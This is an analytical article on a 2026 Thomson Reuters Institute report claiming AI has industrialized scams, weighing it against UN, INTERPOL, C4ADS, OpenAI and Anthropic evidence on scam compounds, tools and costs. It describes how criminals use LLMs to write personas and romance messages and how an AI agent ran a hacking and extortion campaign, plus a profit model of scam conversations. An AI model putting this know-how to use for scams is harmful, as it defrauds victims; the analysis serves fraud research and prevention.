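# "Deception in the AI Age 2026": the Thomson Reuters Institute's report on AI and industrialized scams

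## The report, its thirteen interviews and its argument

*Deception in the AI Age 2026* (2026), subtitled "Understanding, preventing & fighting financial scams", is a report by the Thomson Reuters Institute, the publishing and events arm of the information company Thomson Reuters. The Institute's readers are mostly lawyers, accountants, corporate risk staff and government officials. The report is based on interviews with 13 fraud experts. Its central claim is that artificial intelligence has turned scams into automated, high-volume operations. If so, the number of people a scammer can approach no longer depends mainly on the scammer's time or number of helpers.

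The number of interviews and the central claim come from a summary of the report. The full text was not available, so the experts' names, how the Institute chose them, the figures they relied on and their recommendations are unknown. The Institute has also published several articles on scams since 2024. They show where the argument came from, but they are separate publications with their own interviewees, so this section does not treat their content as findings of the report.

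The report's release date is uncertain. One description dates it to November 2026. But Smith (2026), in *AI and Fraud*, a short post on the blog TaxoDiary, linked to the report's page on 13 October, so the page was online by then. November may be the date of a later promotion or a revised version, or it may be a mistake. Smith credits the Institute with the topic but attributes no particular finding or figure to it, so there is little to learn from the post about the report's contents.

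### Scams, frauds and authorized payments

The Institute distinguishes scams from other kinds of fraud, though people often use the two words interchangeably. In *Scams aren't just fraud*, Rabihah Butler (2025), who manages the Institute's content on risk and fraud, wrote that scams are one kind of fraud and differ from traditional fraud in what the criminal exploits. Traditional fraud exploits a weak system, for instance with a stolen password or manipulated data, while a scam manipulates a person. Ayelet Biger-Levin, founder of the anti-scam company RangersAI, told Butler that a scam is social engineering (manipulating people instead of breaking into machines) that gets someone to disclose personal information or send money to a criminal.

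*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, from the Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian province's investment market regulator, makes the same distinction but defines "fraud" more carefully. The Commission defines a scam as manipulating people into willingly providing information or money. It gives "fraud" two senses. In the narrow sense, a criminal gains access to information or money without the target's knowledge or consent. In the broad, legal sense, fraud is any intentional dishonest activity, including scams. Butler's formula is true only in the broad sense. In the narrow sense, a scam is not fraud, because the victim knew about the payment and agreed to it.

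The broad sense of "fraud" is more useful here: all dishonest gain, including theft through stolen credentials or accounts. A scam is a deception that persuades a person to hand over money or information themselves.

A third term is "authorized payment", which means a payment the account holder makes personally, even if someone tricked them into it. Suppose a caller pretends to work in a bank's security department. If the customer reads out a one-time passcode and the caller uses it to empty the account, the payment is unauthorized, because the caller made it. If the caller instead persuades the customer to move their savings to a "safe account" that the caller controls, the payment is authorized, because the customer made it. The lie is nearly the same in both calls, but the second payment can pass every security check the bank runs.

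Plenty of fraud involves no scam in this sense. *AI-powered fraud* (Butler, 2026) gives two examples from people who work in bank security. In first-party fraud, a real person opens an account that looks ordinary and later uses it dishonestly. A synthetic identity is an invented person with documents and data good enough to pass a bank's identity checks. In both cases, the bank is the one deceived. However, Michal Tresner, who runs the fraud-detection company ThreatMark, told Butler that accounts in synthetic names are often used to move stolen funds, and some of those funds come from scams.

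The Institute does not always follow its own distinction. *Beyond detection* (Butler, 2026), an article on corporate fraud, classes compromised business email, investment scams and vendor fraud as scams. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates an executive's or supplier's email account and asks staff for a payment. Taking over the account is an attack on a system, while the request for payment is a scam that persuades an employee to spend the employer's money. This still fits the definition well enough, but one organization can record the same crime as a scam and another as hacking.

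### How the claim took shape

In this literature, "industrialized" can mean organized, with criminals standardizing the work, dividing it among specialists and repeating it, or automated, with software doing work that people used to do. Writers shift between the two meanings. A scam compound, a guarded site where bosses force many workers, often trafficked, to run scams, is industrial in the first sense even if nobody there uses AI. The central claim of *Deception in the AI Age 2026* depends on automation, but much of the evidence in the earlier articles points to organization.

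The Thomson Reuters Institute was writing about AI and fraud before it described scams as industrialized. Its *2025 Predictions* presented large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text and can hold a conversation, as both a new challenge and part of the solution, since investigators could use them to flag suspicious transactions and summarize cases.

By 20 November 2025 the emphasis was on scale. Biger-Levin told Butler that criminals were using LLMs and AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction, to expand their operations. She also named deepfakes (AI-made images, video or voices of real or invented people) and voice cloning (copying a particular person's voice from recordings). In her view, these make impersonation more believable and so increase "both scale and success". Butler added that organized networks often run these scams, some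 from compounds in Southeast Asia.

Much of this was prediction. Biger-Levin expected the number of victims in the United States to rise over the following 12 to 18 months, a period that runs to May 2027, and Butler wrote that the tipping point had not yet come. Biger-Levin also predicted that the compounds would eventually be "taken down" and that criminals would continue with advanced technology. She came close to suggesting that software could replace a compound's workforce, but she gave no case where it had. The article's main statistic, that 22% of adults reported losing money to scams, came from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a membership organization that runs large consumer surveys. The figure covers scams of every kind, with or without AI.

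Three months later, on 17 February 2026, Butler stated the forecast as fact, writing that "AI has industrialized deception". The sentence is from her own introduction, not a quotation from either of her interviewees, Tresner and Sara Seguin, director of enterprise banking at Alloy, which sells identity checks to financial institutions. Tresner called AI the biggest threat facing financial institutions in 2026, because fraudsters can use it to write convincing content and automate attacks. Seguin spoke of a "measurable increase" in AI-enabled financial crime, but Butler does not give the measurement.

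In the same article's section on fraud as an industrial operation, Tresner describes how a campaign typically starts. The criminals first set up or take over money mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on. Then they deploy automated phishing kits, ready-made packages that harvest personal data. This is persuasive evidence that fraud is organized, because somebody has to arrange where the money will go before anyone contacts the first victim. But it is little evidence of what AI has changed, because phishing kits are much older than LLMs and a gang could run the whole sequence without an LLM.

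The closest claim to the Institute's is in *The Industrialization of Deception*, a Global Anti-Scam Alliance post by Sissi De La Peña, who directs the Alliance's chapter in Mexico. The post sets out more of an argument than Butler's articles, which mostly diagnose the problem. It starts with how people check whether an offer is real. In the Alliance's 2025 survey of 46,000 people in 42 countries, 27% looked for spelling mistakes, 24% read reviews on the same suspicious site and 21% checked whether the company was on social media. AI can supply clean spelling, plausible reviews and a social media profile with an apparent history, so these checks stop working. Technical skill is no longer a barrier either, because criminals can buy tools such as FraudGPT, a chatbot marketed for fraud, as part of a "Scam-as-a-Service" kit. De La Peña also argues that being alert will not be enough if AI raises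 the number of scam attempts each person faces to hundreds or thousands a year. Mexicans already faced an average of 86 in 2024, about one every four days.

The first part of this has some support. People do rely on weak cues, and their confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether they can avoid scams. In the Mexican survey, 76% believed they could recognize a scam, and 63% of those people had become victims, against 59% of all respondents. The survey does not show that confidence causes the losses, since confident people may simply shop and invest online more. The multiplication, the step that most supports the word "industrialization", is a prediction, because De La Peña gives a starting figure of 86 and no later one. The post is dated 10 March 2026 but refers to 2026 as "next year", so she seems to have written it in 2025, before there could be any data for the year in its subtitle.

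Official bodies and companies were using similar language by then. In a threat assessment announced on 16 March 2026, the international police organization INTERPOL (2026) said that agentic AI systems can "autonomously plan and execute complete fraud campaigns" and that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. The first claim is about capability and does not establish how many campaigns criminals actually run this way. Vyntra, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, also warned in its 2026 trends report of a new phase of "industrialised AI".

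So the idea was already in circulation before the Institute's 13 interviews, including in the Institute's own articles, and the experts had very likely already met it. The agreement among these publications is also weaker support than it looks, because several of them seem to repeat the same survey. Butler's figure for the share of adults who lose money comes from the Alliance. Vyntra's figure, 23%, is identical to the one in De La Peña's post and probably has the same origin.

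Butler's article of 1 June 2026 does not mention AI. Drawing on Aaron Frye, founder of Lucid Point Consulting, Butler argues that companies need a separate division for scam prevention because the "scamdemic" is growing "at an exponential rate". Taken literally, this means that some quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, but Butler names neither the quantity nor the period. Still, if scams are growing quickly, the article shows that people inside the industry can describe and explain the growth without mentioning AI.

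The primer *Scam GPT* offers a rival explanation. It was highlighted in October 2025 by *Use of Generative AI in Scams*, a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. *Scam GPT* accepts that generative AI matters for scams, but also points to economic and cultural shifts, such as precarious employment, that make people more willing to take risks, more vulnerable to deception and more likely to become scammers themselves. Butler, by contrast, treats human psychology as constant. If the primer is right, the numbers of victims and scammers could grow even if the tools didn't change, so a rise in scams during the years when AI spread would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

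### What thirteen experts can establish

It helps to take the central claim apart before asking whether interviews can support it. It contains at least four claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Scammers use AI.
2. AI carries out steps that people used to carry out.
3. As a result, scammers reach more people than they otherwise would.
4. As a result of that, more people lose money, or people lose more of it.

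Interviews are a good way to study the first two. In a typical interview study, researchers ask each expert similar open questions, mark transcript passages that share a theme, and continue until new interviews stop producing new themes, a point called saturation. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, analyzed sixty interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria and reached saturation within the first twelve. By that standard 13 is a respectable number, but they cautioned that the result depends on a fairly similar group of people and a focused subject. Fraud experts can be a mixed group, since a bank investigator, a prosecutor and the founder of a software company see different parts of the crime. Spreading 13 interviews over several such professions might leave only two or three people in each.

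The 13 interviews can be good for finding themes even though they are poor for measuring how common those themes are. If the Institute had picked its experts at random, and one expert in five knew of a certain technique and would mention it, the chance that at least one of the 13 would bring it up is 1 − 0.8¹³, or about 94.5%. For a technique that only one expert in twenty knew and would mention, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%, so the interviews could easily miss a new or rare method.

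Suppose 7 of the 13 experts said that most of the scams they see involve AI. That is 54%, with a 95% confidence interval (the usual range of statistical uncertainty) from about 25% to 81%. If all 13 said so, the interval would still reach down to about 75%. These intervals assume that the experts were chosen at random, which is rare in interview studies, so the real uncertainty would probably be greater. The percentage would also describe only experts' opinions, and interviewing more experts would not measure the share of scams that involve AI.

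In any case, the experts have only a partial view of that quantity. A bank's fraud team mostly sees the scams that reach a payment, a software company sees its customers' traffic, and police see what victims report. None of them can reliably tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a fluent, friendly message. Someone who has read De La Peña's argument about vanishing spelling mistakes might reasonably take good spelling as a sign of AI, then cite the number of well-spelled scams as evidence for that argument.

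A single expert can show that something happens. An investigator who has seized a scammer's computer and found the chatbot, its instructions and the resulting conversations has established, without needing a sample, that at least one gang works this way. Experts' detailed knowledge of the order and methods of a scam is valuable too. Tresner's point that mule accounts come before the phishing would be hard to get from a survey of victims, who see only the part of the operation that reaches them. Experts also know which defences fail in daily use, which published statistics often omit.

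The third and fourth claims are about cause. To test them, a researcher would have to compare similar scam operations with and without AI, or follow one operation as it adopts AI while its other circumstances stay the same. But payments have also become faster, cryptocurrency has given criminals another way to move money, and the compounds have grown into large employers of forced labour. An expert who has watched all of this happen at once may have a well-founded opinion about which change mattered most. But no expert has seen how scams would have developed with every change except AI, and interviewing thirteen experts instead of one doesn't supply that comparison.

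### Who the experts work for, and what the publisher sells

How the Institute selected the 13 interviewees matters more than how many there were. The articles give some idea of whom it tends to ask. Four outside experts speak in the pieces from November 2025, February 2026 and June 2026, and all four work for businesses that sell anti-fraud technology or advice. The 13 may be a broader group that includes police officers, academics or people who support victims, but the articles don't show whether it is.

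In those articles, the advice tends to match the interviewee's own product or service. Biger-Levin created ScamRanger, a tool meant to stop scams before they happen, and the article with her interview recommends intervening at first contact. ThreatMark sells behavioural fraud detection, and Tresner mainly recommends that banks move to behaviour-based detection. Seguin, whose company sells risk controls, told Butler that good controls let banks launch products faster and set higher transaction limits. The article based on advice from Frye, who runs a consultancy, suggests that companies document the risks their own teams cannot cover, which makes the case for more resources or for hiring outside consultants.

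The advice may still be right. People who believe in behavioural detection go to work for companies that sell it, and they learn things there that outsiders do not know. But such a group is less likely to include someone who thinks the threat is exaggerated, or that a public agency could deal with it more cheaply than software. A reader with the full report could check this by looking at who employs the experts and whether any of them disagree with the central claim.

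Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in the subject. It has sold CLEAR, a platform that investigators use to search public and commercial records, and Fraud Detect, which looks for suspicious activity in government benefit programmes. Butler's three articles end by inviting readers to contact one of the company's "solutions experts". A Thomson Reuters story on AI-driven fraud in the 2026 tax filing season ends with an advertisement for Checkpoint Edge and CoCounsel, research tools with no particular bearing on catching scammers. The link between the reporting and the sales is open and fairly ordinary for a corporate research institute.

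A company with this interest benefits if its readers believe that the threat is large, new and technological, and that individuals cannot handle it by being careful. Butler's articles lean towards that view. In November 2025 she asked readers to treat scam prevention as a problem of systems design rather than user education. This view helps to sell systems, but there are also good reasons for it that have nothing to do with sales. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Anatomy of trust* describes victims as people responding to engineered manipulation, and "not statistical outliers", which is fairer to them than the common assumption that only foolish people are deceived.

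INTERPOL does not sell fraud software, yet its claim about AI is at least as strong as the Institute's, so commercial interest cannot fully explain the idea's popularity. But police organizations have their own reasons to describe a threat as grave, and the figure of 4.5 times the profit raises the same questions as the 13 interviews about which cases were included, who chose them, and what they were compared with.

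## How a scam operation works and what AI does in it

Romance baiting is a good test of whether scams have been "automated", because it takes so much work. The scammer builds a personal relationship with a stranger over several weeks, then draws them into a false investment, usually in cryptocurrency. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), the full report behind the 16 March announcement, describes it as combining romance fraud with crypto-investment fraud. INTERPOL linked the early cases mainly to crime syndicates from Eastern Asia and has since seen the method spread from Southeast Asia to Africa, Latin America and Europe. If AI has automated romance baiting, people should be doing much less of the work than they used to.

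### The compounds and their workers

Much of the work happens in scam compounds. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries and places 74% of all compounds in the Mekong region, which includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Some compounds cover more than 500 acres and have supermarkets, restaurants and casinos behind walls topped with barbed wire. Other operations occupy a single apartment, house or hotel.

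UN staff interviewed 19 survivors remotely between July and September 2025 and drew on the accounts of at least 30 others. Recruiters had deceived most of the workforce about the job, the conditions or both. Survivors described shifts of 16 to 19 hours, sometimes through the night to reach people in other time zones. Most said that managers had confiscated their passports. Workers who missed their targets faced beatings, fines or sale to another compound, and all the survivors had suffered or seen treatment that the UN human rights office considers torture. In its 2025 primer *ScamGPT*, the research institute Data & Society likewise calls one romance scammer as much a victim as the woman he is scamming.

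The quotas suggest how much money a gang expects from each worker. A man from Bangladesh had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to bring in $200,000, or about $365 a day. A survivor from Thailand reported a target of $9,500 a day, 26 times as much. The Thai figure may have applied to a team. Or managers may have set it too high for anyone to meet, because workers who fell short went into debt to the gang.

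The Bangladeshi figure is easier to reconcile with other evidence. OHCHR cites an estimate that the scam industry in the Mekong region is worth over $43.8 billion a year. Dividing that by 300,000 workers gives $146,000 each, close to the contract's figure of about $133,000 a year. The industry estimate and the worker count are both rough, and some of the workers are probably outside the Mekong, so the match may be partly luck. But we would expect such a match if a gang's income still depended on how many people it had at keyboards.

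Survivors said the compounds also divided the work among separate units, and managers restricted contact between units and access to other floors. A worker may therefore know only one part of the scam.

### From the first search to the laundered money

The evidence on the individual steps comes from different gangs, so it describes a typical operation rather than a particular one. Much of the evidence on software comes from *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS with the Associated Press. After interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, C4ADS examined two sets of tools they used. KT Smart Translation is a translation program, and 007TG is a suite of 13 products for running large numbers of online accounts.

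A gang first needs people to write to. Workers used to search dating apps and social media by hand, or go through lists of phone numbers. The 007TG suite automated part of this work with a program that screened phone numbers across WhatsApp, Telegram and other platforms, but C4ADS does not describe the program as using AI. OHCHR lists finding targets among the uses of AI in scam operations, but does not say how or how often gangs use it this way. Managers still have to decide which countries and kinds of people to target.

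The worker next needs a persona, which used to consist of stolen photographs and a life story that the worker had to remember. An LLM can now write the story, and an image generator can supply pictures of a person who doesn't exist. KT Smart Translation had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A worker could give it information about a profession, which it retained and used to suggest replies that fitted the role, so someone with little schooling could pose as a specialist. Live video is harder to fake, and AI seems to have created a new job in this part of the scam. The security company Group-IB found underground markets recruiting "AI video actors" for live deepfakes.

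Even before LLMs, sending the first message took little labour because programs could send the same text from many accounts at once. AI helps more with writing in many languages. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a different kind of scam, which offers people high pay for trivial online tasks. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write short messages in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole, and few gangs could have found workers who wrote all six.

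Scam operators still seem to value workers who speak the target's language. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) found job advertisements linked to the industry that were aimed at speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish, Norwegian and several other languages. Gangs may want these workers for phone calls, or to check the translation software's output. The advertisements seem to conflict with Di Girolamo's conclusion that operators can now recruit workers regardless of their language skills.

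The weeks of conversation probably take up most of the labour. Without AI, a worker types every message, often from a script, and must keep track of what the persona has told each target. The tools that C4ADS examined help with nearly all of this. SCRM Champion, one of the 007TG products, put 15 platforms on one screen, suggested follow-up messages and could create automated replies. Its developers also wanted it to show whether another worker on the same network had already talked to a target, and to let workers pass targets to each other. It was advertised as having sentiment analysis, which tracks emotional shifts in the target's answers.

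The automated replies come closest to removing the worker from the conversation. Di Girolamo shows that the function existed, but not how often gangs let it run without a person reading the messages. OHCHR says that scams often necessarily involve direct human interaction with the target, even as automation takes over more of the infrastructure around them. "Necessarily" may be too strong, and researchers who interviewed insiders have also tested whether an LLM can handle that interaction.

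Once the target trusts the persona, the scammer brings up money. The gang gives the target an app that looks like a trading platform and makes it show large profits. INTERPOL notes that investment scammers often return the first deposit with some supposed profit, wait for the victim to invest more, and then cut off access. The fake platform is ordinary software that doesn't need an LLM, and AI helps mostly with the supporting material. In the Cambodian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), scammers used ChatGPT to make an image of a fake trading screen, promotional pictures and forged confirmations of stock purchases.

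Someone still has to judge when to ask for money and how much. Trafficked workers have reported being told to try sextortion if the target refuses to invest. This means threatening to publish sexual images of the target, real or AI-made.

The victim then makes an authorized payment. In OpenAI's Cambodian case, the scammers asked victims for screenshots of their transfers as proof. This may mean that the workers who talked to victims had no access to the accounts that received the money.

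From there, according to OHCHR, the money typically passes through mule bank accounts, becomes cryptocurrency and moves between digital wallets. Over-the-counter brokers, who trade directly with their clients, then help to launder it before it returns to ordinary banks. Some of the mules are captives in the compounds. Survivors said that gangs had forced them to open bank accounts or give up the details of existing ones, and one Thai woman faced criminal charges over her accounts even after her rescue. OHCHR mentions laundering as a use of AI but gives little detail. AI can help to forge an identity for a new account, but gangs still need account holders and brokers who will handle the money. Tresner described gangs arranging the accounts before they approach anyone, so a shortage of mules could limit a gang even if its software can manage more conversations.

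Scammers posing as a law firm or police officer later contact some victims and promise to recover their money. INTERPOL calls this recovery fraud, and a gang can find targets for it in the records of finished scams.

AI has changed the parts of the operation that consist of language and images much more than the parts that move money, and the order of the steps has hardly changed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports the same pattern in several kinds of operation, including a scam network apparently in Cambodia. The people OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it.

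### The market in ready-made tools

A gang doesn't have to develop any of this itself. INTERPOL describes criminal marketplaces that sell money-laundering services, phishing tools, fake trading platforms and chatbots for grooming victims. In some cases, groups running scam centres in Southeast Asia bought phishing kits from networks in Eastern Europe, then used networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds.

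Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative, compared the criminals' operating model to "corporate franchising" when the agency released its threat assessment in July 2026. Koroleva reports that the same networks now offer services for laundering money, trafficking people, smuggling migrants and harvesting data. The franchise comparison helps explain how AI spreads among gangs. A franchisee buys a working method instead of inventing one, so when a supplier adds an LLM to its product, every gang that uses the product gets the LLM, even if it has no technical staff.

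Much of the software resembles what an ordinary sales department uses to track which customers have replied, who spoke to them last and whether they are losing interest. The makers of both toolsets advertised them to Chinese businesses that wanted customers abroad, and two of the 007TG products appeared on the digital marketplace of Alibaba Cloud, a large and legitimate provider. The overlap with legitimate business makes it hard to prove that a supplier meant its product for criminals, and Di Girolamo says only that developers "may be" designing these tools for scammers. The evidence for this includes heavy marketing on Telegram, hidden ownership and features for concealing who runs an account.

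Suppliers can also disappear. 007TG shut down in December 2025 and said hackers had compromised its servers. C4ADS could not establish the real reason, but noted that trading effectively stopped at about the same time on Telegram groups linked to Tudou Guarantee, a marketplace strongly associated with the scam industry.

CloudSeven, a 007TG product for supervising staff, took random screenshots of workers' computers, recorded their hours and gave managers AI-generated reports on their behaviour. A gang that had automated its conversations would have little use for it. CloudSeven's code could connect to more than 20 AI models and providers, but C4ADS could not tell which of them, if any, the monitoring component used. Sellers of criminal software have the same reasons as other sellers to advertise "AI", so their lists of features probably overstate the tools workers actually have.

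### Huber's talk at Black Hat

In August 2026 Eric Huber, a senior manager for adversary intelligence and disruption at TD Bank, demonstrated several tools of this kind at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes a program that generates replies and has built-in voice cloning. The worker loads a profile of the victim and an invented persona, and the program uses both to make its replies more convincing. Another program is a dashboard like those that sales teams use. It tracks each victim's progress through the stages of the fraud and sets a daily quota of people for each worker to contact. Workers who miss the quota face punishment.

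Witts reports Huber's emphasis that these tools do not automate attacks. In Huber's words, they "help some poor person do the scamming".

*AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026), another account of the talk, published by the security news site Dark Reading, gives a different impression. It begins with fraud gangs "aggressively industrializing their scam efforts" and concentrates on a tool that produces false identities. Both accounts can be right, because a gang can standardize its work and buy better equipment while people still do the work.

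INTERPOL reports a 54% increase in Notices and Diffusions, the alerts that member countries circulate about wanted people and crimes. Seals cites this figure as further evidence of rapid growth, but describes it as a rise in the number of fraud campaigns INTERPOL tracks, "fueled by AI". INTERPOL lists the increase under better cooperation between police forces, so it may reflect more fraud or more information sharing.

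Huber's evidence supports part of the argument about scale in *Deception in the AI Age 2026*, because an operation can reach more people without becoming fully automatic. If translation and suggested replies let each worker keep up twenty conversations instead of ten, the gang doubles its volume with a person still in every conversation. But the dashboard is evidence against the stronger claim that a scammer's reach no longer depends mainly on labour. Giving each worker a daily contact target and punishing those who miss it makes sense only if the workers' effort still limits how many people the gang reaches.

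This evidence may understate how much scammers have automated. Huber and C4ADS studied tools made for compounds, where human labour would probably last longest because the bosses pay so little for it. A small gang that had handed its conversations over to software would not need a compound, so it would not appear in interviews with survivors or on a dashboard for supervising staff. The survivors in OHCHR's report also entered the compounds between 2021 and 2025, and LLMs have improved a great deal since then. Huber's talk is more recent, but a demonstration of several tools cannot show what every gang uses.

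### Cases from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies can see what scammers ask a model to do, while survivors and banks cannot. One of the most detailed examples is the Cambodian network that OpenAI described on 31 July 2026. OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp and traced the accounts to the area around Poipet, a city known for scam compounds. The scammers used dating personas to introduce investments in cryptocurrency and gold. They also ran gambling scams and impersonated police, sometimes combining several kinds of deception.

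Members of the gang used ChatGPT to create personas, write and translate messages, and produce promotional material. Some also used it to run the workplace. They kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and fines, translated messages between staff, and made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. The job advertisements are strong evidence that AI had not fully replaced human chatters, since the gang was still recruiting them despite having access to a capable LLM.

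OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, a small number for a supposedly high-volume industry. OpenAI did not know the full scale of the losses and could not verify the scammers' statements that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars. It also could not determine whether any particular user was a willing criminal or a captive.

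OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a more automated case. A network in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Some of its staff typed requests into ChatGPT, and the network also used an automated chatbot to draw targets in. The news digest *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams, fake law firms* adds that the targets received romantic and sexually explicit messages on Telegram, then a series of "missions" that required larger and larger payments. OpenAI called the operation "semi-automated" and said its combination of manual and automated work was unusual.

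In the third case, Anthropic (2025) reported on a supplier, a Telegram bot that used AI models, including Anthropic's own model, Claude, to help write romance messages. According to *'Vibe-hacking' is now a top AI threat*, an article about Anthropic's findings, the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" (one with high emotional intelligence). It helped people who were not native English speakers write warm, persuasive messages to targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. In one example, a user uploaded a picture of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him.

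The user in that example still had to choose the target, ask for the compliment and send it. The figure of 10,000 counts the bot's users, not confirmed scammers or victims. A request for a compliment doesn't show whether anyone received the message or sent money as a result.

These cases also come from a selective record. Anthropic says in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. This should make automation look more common than it is, because an automated scam would be more novel than a worker translating messages. But there is also a bias in the other direction. Group-IB reports a growing number of "Dark LLMs", which criminals run on their own computers. A gang would have good reason to use one, since OpenAI and Anthropic ban scammers when they find them, and conversations automated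 this way would leave no trace in either company's records.

### INTERPOL's account of AI agents

INTERPOL's statement that AI agents can plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns seems to contradict nearly all of this. In INTERPOL's full report, an agent studies its victims, collects their login details, breaks into their systems, selects valuable data, calculates how large a ransom to demand and writes an alarming ransom note. INTERPOL's announcement summarized the sequence as "from reconnaissance to ransom demands".

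Unlike romance baiting, these steps don't involve creating a persona, winning a stranger's trust or presenting a false investment. INTERPOL's footnote gives Anthropic's August 2025 report as the example, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Warns of ‘Sophisticated’ Cybercrime Via Claude LLM* describes a case from that report that matches the steps. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal personal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

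This was a serious crime but not a scam, since the attacker broke into computer systems and any victim who paid would have been responding to a real threat. It is doubtful whether the case even meets INTERPOL's own definition of financial fraud, which requires "deceptive actions". The example is evidence that AI agents can carry out much of a hacking and extortion campaign, but it provides little evidence about whether they can run a scam that depends on deceiving someone for weeks.

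Since then, evidence from hacking has strengthened INTERPOL's claim. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens, the digital keys that keep a user signed in, from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

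A hacking agent can detect within seconds whether an attempt has worked and retry if it fails. A romance-baiting agent would have to wait for a person to answer, might not learn for weeks whether its approach was working, and could lose the target for good with one odd message. It would also need somewhere to send the money. These differences could explain why criminals have automated hacking faster than courtship, but they don't show that an LLM can't conduct the courtship.

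Group-IB describes scam call centres where synthetic voices and AI responders handle some of the calls and LLMs coach the staff, but human scammers still take over at the critical stages. This description fits the evidence on romance baiting, but Group-IB's finding that fully autonomous AI-driven cybercrime "isn't here yet" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's hacking cases of 2026.

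## Why cheaper conversations let scammers reach more people

A scammer who spends less on each conversation can afford to talk to people who are less likely to pay, which is the economic reason to expect "high-volume" scams. This argument is older than LLMs and began with a puzzle about email.

### Why an absurd email can pay

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at advance-fee scams, which promise a fortune in return for a smaller payment up front. He asked why the senders kept naming a country that readers already associated with scams when they could just as easily have named another. On one website that collected such emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country.

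Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued from the scammer's costs. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a long correspondence, and someone who backs out at the last step takes up about as much time as someone who pays. An absurd story keeps nearly everyone who would back out later from replying. A more believable email would bring more replies and probably more victims, but the wasted conversations would cost the scammer more than the extra victims paid.

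Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails made money. It suggests that newcomers may copy the Nigerian story because it is cheap and has worked before, and that most of them may fail. That could well be right, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the emails. A scammer has a reason to avoid people who won't pay whenever a conversation takes time or money.

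Herley also considered the case where a failed attempt costs nothing, as with spam, and the scammer has no reason to leave anyone out. In April 2023, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued in *LLMs and Phishing*, on Schneier on Security, that LLMs would bring the cost of a whole conversation closer to zero. They thought the limit on human-run scams was the labour of persuading people to pay, rather than the number who replied.

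### What a conversation has to earn

A simple model shows how much depends on that labour:

Profit per person contacted = r(vg − c) − m

Here m is the cost of the first message, r is the share of people who reply, c is the cost of a conversation, v is the share of conversations that end in payment, and g is the average gain from a payment. A conversation brings in vg on average, so it is worth having only if vg exceeds c, or equivalently if v exceeds c/g. Herley gives the same condition in other symbols, requiring the share of targets who would pay to exceed C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attempt and G is the gain net of that cost, so G + C equals g.

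For example, if a scam gains an average of $2,000 from each victim who pays and each conversation costs $50, at least 2.5% of conversations, or one in 40, must end in payment for the scammer to break even. If each conversation costs $1, 0.05% is enough, or one in 2,000.

These figures are invented but plausible. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put the average crypto payment to scams at $2,764 in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. Fifty dollars is reasonable even for compounds that pay their workers little or nothing, because time spent on one target can't be spent on another. The Bangladeshi worker whose contract required about $365 a day had to bring in roughly $23 an hour over a 16-hour shift, so $50 is a little over two hours of his time.

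The $1 figure is probably high for text conversations. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten LLMs play a seller who gives away patio furniture but asks for the delivery fee in advance. LLMs also played the buyers, and both sides of 1,200 short conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. Romance baiting takes far more messages, but $1 leaves room for them. For phone calls, Fred Heiding, who studies AI phishing, wrote that a worker in the Philippines paid $2 an hour would still be more profitable than an AI voice. He expected that to change, and it may already have.

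The cost of a conversation also affects which first message is most profitable. Suppose a gang writes to a million people at a tenth of a cent per message. An implausible message draws replies from 100 people, 10 of whom pay. A plausible message draws replies from 10,000 people, 50 of whom pay.

| First message | Conversations | Victims who pay | Profit at $50 per conversation | Profit at $1 per conversation |
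|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 100 | 10 | $14,000 | $18,900 |
| Plausible | 10,000 | 50 | −$401,000 | $89,000 |

When a conversation costs $50, the gang needs the absurd story, because the plausible one would ruin it. Once the cost falls to $1, the plausible story earns nearly five times as much as the absurd one. A gang that switches holds 100 times as many conversations and finds five times as many victims, though most of the 9,900 extra people who reply would never pay.

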